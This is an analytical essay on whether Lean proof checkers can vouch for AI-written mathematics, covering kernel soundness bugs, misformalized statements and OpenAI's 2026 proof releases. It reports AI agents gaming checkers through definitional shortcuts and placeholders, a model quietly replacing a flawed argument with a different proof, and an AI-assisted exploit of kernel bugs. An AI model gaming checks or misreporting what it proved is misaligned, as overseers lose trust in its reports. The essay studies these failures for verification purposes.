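How much of this worry is justified depends partly on what AI-written proofs are like. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared formal proofs from OpenAI's library with proofs written by people. His random sample of 96 of the library's 524 projects contains about 36,000 theorems. The human-written proofs came from mathlib, Lean's main library, whose contributors review one another's work, and from two less polished research projects. An AI coding agent wrote the code for the study, and Aryal tested the code's measurements against theorems they had to obey.

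When Lean checks a proof, it first turns it into a detailed record of every step. Aryal measured these records, and in particular the intermediate claims in them. Authors often prove such a claim once and then refer back to it. If its proof has *p* steps and the author uses it *u* times, naming it makes the whole proof shorter when

(u − 1)p > u + 1

A claim with a ten-step proof saves 20 steps and adds 4 if the author uses it three times. If she uses it only once, it saves none and adds 2.

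| | mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a typical theorem's proof | 18.5 | 29 | 27 |
| Proofs made longer by their intermediate claims | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Share of the available shortening achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same, in proofs that use no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

The last two rows compare, on a logarithmic scale, how much the authors shortened their proofs with how much they could have by proving each repeated piece once and reusing it. Automation here means commands that tell Lean to fill in routine steps, which it often does repetitively. Even without automation, OpenAI's proofs contain many intermediate claims that don't shorten them and lack others that would have.

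Aryal did not test any readers, and his figures are weaker evidence about readability than they look. An intermediate claim that a proof uses only once makes the proof longer but may also make it easier to follow, much as a heading does. About three-quarters of mathlib's intermediate claims are used only once. Leaving a repeated argument unnamed is more of a problem, because a reader may work through it several times before noticing that it is the same. But naming the repeated arguments would halve the length of only about 1% of OpenAI's proofs and 0.1% of mathlib's.

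Also, people normally read the code from which Lean makes these records, or an accompanying paper, rather than the records themselves. Aryal's method recognises repetition only when two pieces are identical, so it misses general lemmas that mathematicians apply to many different cases, and these may do the most to make a long argument intelligible. The study gives some reason to think that OpenAI's proofs are clumsily organised, but hardly any to think that people could not read them.

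### Transferability

Whether people could read a proof may matter even if nobody has read it. Mathematicians routinely rely on results they have not checked, which Gamburd compares to accepting a promissory note. Anyone with the training can ask for the demonstration and follow it. If no human could follow it, the result would be more like an article of faith. On this view, premise 1 should require only that someone *could* check the claim, and perhaps understand it, not that someone has.

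The philosopher Kenny Easwaran had already worked out a more precise idea in "Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability" (2009). He was answering Don Fallis, who had argued since 1997 that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs. The usual example is a version of Miller's primality test that Michael Rabin developed. To test a large odd number *n*, a computer picks smaller numbers at random and does a short calculation with each. If *n* is not prime, at least three-quarters of the numbers it might pick will expose this. The chance that such an *n* passes *k* rounds is therefore at most

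(1/4)ᵏ

which for 20 rounds is less than one in a trillion. Mathematicians would still not say that anyone had proved *n* to be prime. Yet they accept proofs that are hundreds of pages long, leave out steps or depend on computers, and the risk of error in those is surely greater. Fallis asked what could justify the difference.

Easwaran answers that the proofs mathematicians accept are *transferable*. Roughly, an expert who goes through such a proof can become convinced of the result from the proof alone. A record of Rabin's test is not transferable. The reader can repeat the calculation for each of the 20 numbers, but they are good evidence only if the author picked them at random, and the reader has to take the author's word for that. A dishonest author could have tried thousands of numbers and published 20 that failed to show that *n* is composite. The reader could pick 20 numbers of her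 own, but then she would be running a new test instead of verifying the author's.

Fallis replied in "Probabilistic Proofs and the Collective Epistemic Goals of Mathematicians" (2011). He agrees that the community's goals matter as well as each mathematician's, but denies that the goals served by transferability can explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs altogether. He has a good case. If transferability is meant to protect readers from careless or dishonest authors, rerunning the test with fresh numbers does that very well. Mathematicians also accept the classification of finite simple groups, although no expert has become convinced of it by working through the whole proof.

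Transferability does not require understanding in Thurston's sense, since an expert can confirm each step of a proof without seeing the idea behind it. Whether a Lean proof is transferable depends on what "going through" it means. Anyone who has the file can run Lean on it again, so she need not trust the AI system that wrote the proof or the company that published it. But she sees only the result, so she has to trust Lean. If rerunning the check counts as going through the proof, the nearly one million lines that Nie and colleagues' agents wrote are as transferable as a page of Euclid. If an expert has to follow the steps herself, those lines are not transferable in practice, and neither is the human proof of the classification.

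## Whether a proof checker can end the chain

How much trust Lean requires depends on how the program reaches its verdict, and on what exactly the verdict is about.

### From statement to verdict

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, followed by a request for the axioms it uses:

```lean
theorem swap_order (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
#print axioms swap_order
```

The first line is the statement that, given two claims, p and q, and a proof h that both are true (∧ means "and"), q and p are both true. The second line is the *proof term*, an expression that assembles the proof from its parts. In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair, so h has a first half, h.1, that proves p and a second half, h.2, that proves q. The proof term swaps the two halves.

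The kernel works out what the term proves and compares the result with the statement. Since h.2 proves q and h.1 proves p, the pair ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ proves "q and p", which matches the statement. If the author had written ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, Lean would have rejected the theorem, because the first part would be a proof of p where the statement requires a proof of q.

The third line prints every axiom, or unproved assumption, that the theorem depends on, including those used by earlier theorems it cites. This one depends on none. Most mathematics in Lean needs at least one of three standard axioms, which the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes as benign. One of them lets a mathematician choose an element from any nonempty collection. An author who cannot finish a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Lean records the gap as another axiom, so the gap appears in the list.

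The proof term of a serious theorem can be enormous, and hardly anyone writes one by hand. People instead write commands called tactics, which make Lean search for a term. The command `by decide` is enough to prove that 2 + 2 is not 5. The programs behind these commands are large and sometimes faulty, and the commands may come from an unreliable AI system. Neither affects the kernel's result, because the kernel checks the term itself, however it was produced. Similarly, someone who has the factors of a large number can check them by multiplying, no matter who found them.

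The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn built one of the first systems of this kind, Automath, in the late 1960s. The principle that a small, simple program should be able to check every proof is now named after him. With such a program, readers don't have to rely on the author's reputation to judge whether a proof is valid. De Branges's colleagues had to decide whether a man with his record was worth reading, but if he had sent them a Lean file, his record would have added no evidence about whether the proof was valid.

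### The Kepler conjecture

The alternative to formal checking is to find more referees, and Thomas Hales found out how far that can go. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, where the balls fill

π / √18 ≈ 74%

of the space. Hales announced a proof in 1998, after finishing the last part with his student Samuel Ferguson. Like Appel and Haken, he reduced infinitely many possibilities to a finite list, in this case of about 5,000 arrangements. He ruled them out by computer, which meant solving around 100,000 optimisation problems. The proof came to some 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

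The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, when most papers get one or two. After four years they reported that they were 99% certain of Hales's proof but could not certify all the calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal still published the paper in 2005.

The referees had found no serious mistake, but they had reached the limit of what people are willing and able to read, and a thirteenth referee would have faced the same three gigabytes. In 2003 Hales began a project called Flyspeck to put the whole proof, calculations included, into a form that proof assistants could check. He and about twenty collaborators published a list of errors in the original proof during the project and finished it in August 2014.

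Most of the formal proof was written in HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel has fewer than 500 lines of code. A person who doubts the result can start with those lines and a statement about packing balls, instead of going through the text and calculations of the 1998 proof. The same kernel checks every other theorem in HOL Light, so a person who has examined it doesn't have to examine it again for the next theorem.

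### What is left to trust

Someone who accepts a formally checked theorem still relies on at least six things.

| | What could be wrong | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | It does not say what the mathematician meant | Anyone who knows the subject and can read some Lean |
| Definitions | A familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning | The same people, though there may be many definitions |
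| Axioms | The proof assumes something unproved | Anyone who prints the list |
| Kernel | A bug lets an invalid step through | Specialists who read its code, or a second kernel |
| Compiler | The running program differs from its source code | Programmers who build the kernel in another way |
| Hardware | A chip miscalculates | Anyone with a different computer |

Lean's developers recommend more caution with proofs that may be meant to mislead than with proofs that may contain honest mistakes. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the first group. For everyday work, a pair of blue ticks in the editor is enough. The ticks mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of the statement, given everything the file imports. Printing the axioms then shows whether the proof of an imported theorem was incomplete.

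A malicious file needs stricter checking, because Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean is reading them. Such a program could add a theorem without sending it to the kernel, or change what the symbols in the statement mean. The strictest procedure uses a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a separate file that she trusts. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox to prevent damage, exports the finished proof term, and confirms that the term proves her statement. It then passes the term to Lean's kernel and, optionally, to nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust.

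Reading a kernel's source code is not quite enough, because a compiler could add hidden instructions, as Ken Thompson explained in "Reflections on Trusting Trust" (1984). Suppose a programmer alters a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code will notice, so he also makes the compiler add both alterations whenever it compiles a compiler. He builds this compiler once and then deletes both alterations from the source. The source code of the compiler and the password program now looks innocent, but each new compiler that people build with the old one contains the trick. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code "that you did not totally create yourself."

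A compiler altered in a similar way could make Lean's kernel accept a false theorem, which is one of the steps in DeMillo and Lipton's regress. The usual reply is to use a second compiler, and in 2005 David Wheeler showed how to test a suspect compiler by rebuilding it with an unrelated one and comparing the results. Proof checking is easier to protect because different checkers only have to agree on whether a proof is valid. Slides from the Lean project (2026) list four kernels: the official one in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself. To get a false theorem past several of these, an attacker would have to tamper with each of the compilers that built them.

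This reply is good but not conclusive. The standard Rust compiler and the popular C++ compiler Clang share a large component called LLVM, so two kernels written in different languages may be less independent than they seem. A determined sceptic could write a small kernel in an old language and build it with a compiler that predates Lean, and so could hardly contain an instruction aimed at it. The regress never quite stops, but each further step makes an attack harder and gives a reader less to worry about. Hardware errors are the easiest to deal with, because a stray error in one chip will not occur at the same point in another.

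### Right proofs of the wrong statement

In practice, mistakes in the formal statement are a more common problem than tampered compilers. Tao's *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026) describes one from a project to formalize results about prime numbers. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's AI prover, very quickly proved an inequality with a term written as n^(3/2). But Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 3/2 became 1 and the term became n. For n = 100, the term should have been 1,000 but was 100.

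Tao took the blame for not carefully enough reviewing the statement, which GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had translated. He had let it through because Lean accepted it and it "looked" right. He says a human formalizer might have noticed that the inequality was suspiciously easy to prove. He also thinks someone would eventually have found the mistake when trying to use the inequality for something else. Nie and colleagues' agents found one of their own mistakes in the classification of finite simple groups this way. The last theorem in a project has no such protection because nothing further depends on it, so Tao makes it a condition that people state the final theorems correctly.

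Misformalizations can be harder to see than a wrong exponent. One example in *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* is a theorem named "primes_are_odd", which assumes that p is a prime number and that p equals 4, and concludes that p is odd. No number satisfies both assumptions, so the theorem is true but has nothing to do with odd primes. Most people would spot a contradiction between two assumptions on one line, but they might miss one that arose from a dozen assumptions, each harmless by itself.

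A mistake in a definition is harder to see. Suppose somebody formalizes the four-colour theorem and defines a map as "four-colourable" if each country can have one of four colours, but forgets to require that neighbouring countries have different ones. The theorem still has the correct wording, "every map is four-colourable", but a program can prove it by colouring every country red.

AI systems sometimes use shortcuts in place of real proofs. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite a group of research agents in 2026 for which 34 of 71 Lean tasks counted as complete because of a shortcut in a definition. They also cite an audit of another AI model's proofs that rejected 19 of 44 because they used a placeholder for the missing argument. The placeholder is easy to catch because it appears in the list of axioms, but a shortcut in a definition does not appear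 there.

These figures come from particular systems and tasks and do not show how often misformalization happens in general. But there is a reason to expect it among theorems that Lean has accepted. Checking removes many of the mistakes that make a statement false, because a false statement cannot be proved and the failure is a clue. It does not catch mistakes that make a statement too weak, because the proof becomes easier and Lean accepts it. A system rewarded for passing the checker will also tend to find whatever weaknesses the statement has.

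The first sort of mistake occurred when AI agents translated CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness, from Rocq to Lean. The translation of one theorem left out two of its assumptions. According to *CompCert4Lean* (2026), the agents proved a counterexample, which the kernel checked, and this showed that the statement needed repair. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports the second sort of mistake, in which agents working on a theory from quantum physics sometimes proved a weaker version of the intended theorem. Other agents or people caught these mistakes by comparing the formal statement with the original.

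*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that keeps track of this comparison. It records whether each numbered result in a mathematical paper is missing from the Lean code, present without a proof, only partly matched, or fully formalized. An agent cannot get a result marked as fully formalized just by writing code that compiles. Somebody or something must still judge whether the Lean statement means the same as the paper's, and the kernel cannot do that because the paper's version is in English.

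### Bugs in the checker

A soundness bug is more alarming than a misformalization because it could put any theorem in doubt, but a suspicious proof that passes the checker does not always reveal one. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, presents a proof of the theorem a few lines long, with blue ticks. Lean lets an author run a long calculation as compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel do it, and take the result as an axiom. For one operation on text, the compiled code gave a different answer from the operation's definition. The proof could use the two answers to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

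The kernel had worked correctly. The trick would have fooled a reader who saw only the ticks, but it was visible in the list of axioms, which contained a fourth entry besides the standard three. Trail of Bits reports that Lean's developers fixed the more dangerous part of the fault about three hours after hearing of it, and the rest within five days.

Kernels also have bugs. According to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody ever reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. Lean 4's developers added features to make the kernel faster, and these introduced some bugs. Rocq's kernel is older and has many interacting features, and its developers keep a public list of critical bugs. People working with AI have found seven bugs there. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026),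 it did not affect anyone who used comparator.

A soundness bug in Lean's kernel came to light through the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a version of nanoda that was a week out of date. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction, which no sound kernel would accept.

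In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains that the two kernels had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check when it processed one complicated kind of definition. The other kernel, nanoda, made that check but skipped a different one, a bug its developers had since repaired. The old version of nanoda accepted the part of the proof that Lean's kernel never checked. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested another explanation, that AI models have recently become good enough to find such bugs.

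Two separately written proof checkers will rarely fail on the same ordinary proof, but this is less reassuring when someone is searching for a flawed proof that both will accept. A person or an AI system that knows of one bug in each checker only has to construct a proof that exploits both.

De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. De Moura describes the bug as a mistake in the program, not in the theory behind it. He concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that people must keep both kernels up to date. A third kernel would not necessarily have helped, because lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel, from which its author had carried over the relevant part. The organisation that develops Lean promised to pay for more testing and more independent kernels, according to the Lean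 Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026).

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists repairs for three further soundness bugs and one possible one, found through closer scrutiny. One of the three could have got past comparator when people used it without an external kernel. The list is reassuring about the developers but less so about the kernel as it stood in July.

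*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, acknowledges that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that for all its author knows, "a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow". Each feature that developers put in Lean's kernel makes Lean faster or more convenient, but it also gives people more code to examine.

Still, a soundness bug does not make existing theorems false, and people can easily find out whether their proofs relied on it by running every proof through the repaired kernel. kiota, a newer kernel written from scratch, checks all of mathlib in about 37 minutes, according to Lean's *Checker "kiota"*. No journal could have its entire back catalogue refereed again in an afternoon. Kempe's mistake lasted eleven years and the Collatz "disproof" lasted three days, though the comparison makes Lean look a little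 better than it should, since Kempe's result was believable and people had every reason to be suspicious of Kumar's.

The most thorough safeguard is to prove that the checker is correct. Carneiro lists this as one of three safeguards, with testing and independent reimplementation. He thinks testing is the least effective against soundness bugs, because they tend to be in places where the developer never imagined a mistake. lean4lean is a kernel written in Lean so that people can prove things about it in Lean. The later version of Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* reports a proof that parts of the kernel are correct, and the attempt has exposed a soundness bug. In the same work, while formalizing his earlier pen-and-paper account of Lean's logic, Carneiro found an error in a technical lemma, which turned several theorems back into conjectures. He says that his proof that the logic is sound still holds,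 because it can be argued another way.

A proof in Lean that a Lean checker is correct is a little like Roxanne's test of her petrol gauge, since a faulty Lean might accept a faulty proof. But it is a better test than hers, because a bug will usually make the proof fail, as it did for Carneiro. Another option is to check the proof in a different proof assistant. Kumar had earlier helped to write Candle, a version of HOL Light, and he and his colleagues checked its correctness proof in another system, HOL4. That proof extends to the machine code, so Candle does not rely on an unverified compiler in the way Thompson feared. Trusting the proof still requires trusting HOL4, so this shortens the regress without ending it.

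### How much is left to read

Premise 3, that what a machine does is not checking in the required sense, looks doubtful for a kernel because the kernel's verdict depends on the grounds for the claim. If an author changes one step so that it no longer follows, a working kernel will reject the proof.

A kernel may check proofs even if, as a critic can object, it is only an instrument that a person has to vouch for. Somebody has to vouch for referees too, and they still check proofs. A referee may also understand why an argument works, which is valuable for the reasons Thurston gave, but that understanding does not make each step valid. Hales's referees could have certified his calculations just as well without it.

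A proof checker's kernel can plausibly end a chain of deference, but only for the narrow claim that a certain formal statement follows from certain axioms. To know the theorem that mathematicians care about, a person also needs to know that the formal statement means what they take it to mean. The chain therefore splits into two branches, one ending in the kernel and the other in whoever compared the formal statement with the intended one.

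Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, recommends this division of labour, in which the verifier checks the answer and a human checks the question. It won't satisfy someone who takes premise 1 to require a person to examine the grounds, because the human who reads the theorem's statement learns only what is claimed, not whether it is true. For her to know the theorem when no one has read the proof, the kernel has to count as having checked it.

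The division would help little if the statement took as long to read as the proof. In *Lean Atlas*, Yanahama and Sannai (2026) counted the declarations, meaning definitions and theorems, that a person would still have to read in six Lean projects. Their program starts from a theorem and collects the definitions its statement mentions, then whatever those definitions depend on, and so on. It skips anything that appears only in a proof, because the kernel has already checked that.

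| Project | Average reduction | Example | Declarations behind it | Left to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | over 99% | A version of the prime number theorem | 309 | 1 |
| Carleson's theorem | 96% | The classical theorem | 1,963 | 5 |
| Brownian motion | 94% | The construction is a Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| Physics library | 69% | Wick's theorem | 196 | 94 |
| Fermat's last theorem | 60% | A milestone credited to Wiles | 25 | 16 |
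| Digital signatures | 27% | A lemma about one encoding scheme | 33 | 22 |

The 1 in the first row is the theorem's own statement, which uses only terms from Lean's libraries. For Carleson's theorem, a result about when sums of waves converge, a reader has 5 declarations to compare with a textbook instead of 1,963 to work through, so a single person can do the check.

The saving is small when a project consists largely of definitions. The digital-signature project is about a system people designed, so a claim about its security depends on how the formalization describes that system. Six projects is also a small sample, and Yanahama and Sannai wrote the digital-signature formalization themselves. They point out that they counted declarations, not hours. One definition may be a line long and another may take a specialist a week.

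They also assume that everything in mathlib is correct. This is reasonable for the older parts, which many people have read and thousands of later proofs use. Someone who won't assume it has much more to read, since even a short statement about prime numbers depends on the library's definitions of number, order and limit. She can at least share the work with the library's other users.

How far people can rely on the division may depend on the quality of the definitions in large AI-written projects. Chow, Liao and Qin (2026), in *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem*, describe a proof of one theorem in geometry that takes 1.9 million lines of Lean and uses only the three standard axioms. They think people will soon be unable to review such proofs line by line, and they want people to scrutinize the definitions and statements. But *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026)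 describes a smaller project, written by an AI agent with some human guidance, in which an expert reviewer found that the definitions were the weakest part. The agent tended to define exactly what the current proof needed and nothing more general. Such definitions are often unfamiliar, so a reader cannot simply compare them with a textbook.

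## Who checked what in OpenAI's mathematics of 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. AI agents had found the proof, an AI model had translated it into Lean, and Lean's proof checker had accepted the translation. Whether anyone could know from this that the theorem was true depends partly on who had examined what a proof checker cannot check.

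The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for settling the problem, which requires a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that the motion stays smooth, while C and D say that it can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D for a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth outside force acting on it.

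### From a rumour to a Lean file

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, so they set agents running on an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They assigned some groups to look for a proof that the motion stays smooth and others to look for a case where it breaks down, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

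The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents running at once. They finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents exchanged 2.7 million messages in the work on Navier–Stokes. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours writing the Lean version and getting Lean to accept it.

People chose the problem and steered the search. But in its account, OpenAI does not mention anyone reading the proof before the announcement, and it names no outside checker. According to The Next Web, the company told reporters about the result on a press call before publishing the proof. It then released a 166-page paper and a public repository of Lean code, which Gamburd puts at 616,000 lines.

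### The state of each link

Soon afterwards Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the Lean code with the paper and found that the two differ. Anders Hansen, a mathematician at Cambridge, nevertheless thinks that the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

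| Link | What has to be right | Who or what has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | It says what the Clay Institute asked | Hansen thinks it does; OpenAI names no outside checker |
| Definitions | "Smooth", "solution" and so on have their usual meanings | OpenAI names no outside checker |
| Lean proof | Every step follows | Lean; OpenAI reports no result from an independent kernel |
| Written proof | The 166 pages contain no serious mistake | Specialists have studied parts of it; soon after its release, nobody had publicly claimed to have read it all |
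| Match | The paper and the code give the same argument | Bastounis and colleagues compared two passages closely and found differences in both |

The theorem depends only on the formal statement, the definitions and the Lean proof. The written proof matters to people who want to follow the argument, and so does whether it matches the code.

OpenAI names no outside checker, but someone outside the company may still have looked, since anyone can download the code and run it through another kernel. About a month after the announcement, Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reported that independent researchers were still checking the solution.

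The definition of a solution probably deserves the most care. Statement C says that, for some starting motion and some force, no smooth solution lasts for all time. If the Lean definition accidentally required something no flow could satisfy, the theorem would be trivially true because nothing would count as a solution. The great length of OpenAI's proof is weak evidence against such a mistake, since a trivially true theorem would have a short proof, but a model translating a long argument might miss the short one.

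Mathematicians also disagree about whether statement C is the right question. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". The loophole is presumably the outside force, because many people want to know whether a fluid can break down without one. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can.

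A force of zero counts as a smooth force, so their result, if correct, would also establish one of the statements OpenAI claims, without relying on OpenAI's proof. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) says that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the result's formal statement matches the real problem. The proof also depends on a numerical certificate that the team had not yet released.

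Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof in the 166-page paper was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting. Since hardly anyone could get through it, the belief that the proof was correct must have come mostly from Lean, which had checked the code and not the paper.

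### Two proofs of one theorem

Bastounis and colleagues' first example is a lemma about solving an equation Nφ = F. Here F is a smooth function on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and N measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction. The lemma limits the size of the solution φ and its first m derivatives. The paper and the Lean code give different limits:

- Paper: size of φ, up to m derivatives ≤ constant × size of F, up to m + 4 derivatives
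- Lean: size of φ, up to m derivatives ≤ constant × size of F, up to m + 5 derivatives

The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both arguments write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers, where a larger |k| means a finer wave. The smoother F is, the faster the fine waves shrink. With m + 4 derivatives under control, the wave for k is no bigger than a constant times (1 + |k|) to the power −(m + 4). Solving the equation can enlarge it by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by m more such factors. That leaves

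(1 + |k|)⁻³

Roughly r pairs have |k| close to r, so the sum over all the waves behaves like the sum of 1/r² for r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is finite. The Lean proof assumes one more derivative of F and ends with the power −4, which also gives a finite sum. The extra assumption makes its result weaker, but the result must have been enough, because Lean accepted the rest of the proof.

By this reckoning, the paper's stronger bound also looks correct, but Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether the written proof is right.

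Their second example goes further. To show that two solutions of the equations must be the same, the paper bounds an integral involving the difference between their pressures. The Lean code bounds the same integral by a different expression, which also depends on how steeply the difference between the two velocities varies. The paper cites a known theorem at this point, which the Lean proof doesn't use. The Lean bound holds at every moment, while the paper claims its bound only for "almost every" moment. Neither bound follows straightforwardly from the other.

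Such differences are easy to produce. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The wrong proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which cannot be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1 and p(0) is 1. They asked for this argument as a Lean proof. The model returned a correct Lean proof based on the true factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). An AI system that has to keep revising its translation until Lean accepts it has every reason to do this. When the original argument is wrong, a faithful translation will never pass.

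Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation. They say that working out what an ambiguous mathematical text means can be harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding for every computer program whether it will ever stop, which no computer can do. This claim is about all possible texts, so it doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate. A person can compare a paper with its code one lemma at a time, as Bastounis and colleagues did, although Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that it took them two weeks of detailed checking to notice the discrepancy.

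Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy. According to Hindustan Times, the company also says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That fits how the work was divided, since one model found the argument and another formalized it.

If Bastounis and colleagues are right, the theorem keeps its support, because Lean's check never depended on the paper. They say the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. The theorem may even be slightly better supported, since a mistake in one argument need not occur in the other. But the two arguments seem to follow the same overall plan, and Lean has checked only one of them.

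The paper, however, has less support than it seemed to. A mathematician who needs the four-derivative bound cannot cite the Lean proof for it, and has to check the lemma as she would anyone else's.

The discovery matters most to people who accept premise 3, that nothing a machine does counts as checking. In their view, the theorem will become knowledge only when people have gone through the grounds for it. The paper was the obvious place to start, and they can still read it, but they can no longer assume that Lean has ruled out mistakes in the text.

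### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 families of related results. It had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems and chose the results it judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

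OpenAI released Lean versions of "many" of the proofs and promised more. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results had gone out without full verification. If the representative meant that half of the manuscripts had no complete Lean proof, that would be around 360 manuscripts, but "full verification" could mean something else.

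The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying assumptions and, in one case, updating a citation. Fakti reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit.

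Within a day or so, OpenAI had changed or withdrawn 17 manuscripts, about 2% of the total. That figure doesn't estimate the error rate, because it doesn't show how many manuscripts the audit covered or how closely it checked them. One wrong sign led to the withdrawal of three papers, which shows how errors spread along a chain.

The faulty argument presumably had no faithful Lean version. But a Lean proof of the theorem would not have guaranteed that the manuscript was free of the error, because a model asked to formalize the argument might have found a different, correct proof, if there was one, and left the manuscript unchanged.

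Outside readers had barely started going through the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, went through 30 in his field and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even reading the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the results, but the group has not endorsed them.

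Alex Townsend of Cornell University, whom Infobae also quotes, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That seems right. Mixing them with the others makes the whole batch harder to use, because readers must first find out what has been checked in each manuscript.

### The August proofs and First Proof

People have looked more closely at ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments, and people then wrote them up with the model's help. The model formalized them afterwards.

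Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined what reviewers had established about these results by late August. They read 18 reviews, each about one of the ten chapters, and sorted the criticisms by severity, but did not recheck the ten proofs. They used the category of confirmed error only for a false statement, an invalid step or a counterexample. They had separate categories for gaps in the argument, omissions that a reader could fill in, and parts that nobody had checked deeply enough to judge.

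It is encouraging that no confirmed error remains in any of the main results, but the reviews are uneven. Three chapters had only one review each, and several reviewers left parts unchecked. For example, one reviewer recalculated a central constant in the first chapter, about 0.6044, without deriving all the estimates around it. Some reviewers may also have used AI, and the archive does not always show whether they did. The collection of reviews comes from a project that the Sienickis belong to, so they were partly judging their own project's work.

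Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, is the most doubtful. One of its two reviewers wanted only minor changes, but the other asked for a major revision because some of the analysis was too compressed for anyone to verify independently. Neither found an error, but the Sienickis class the chapter as incompletely verified.

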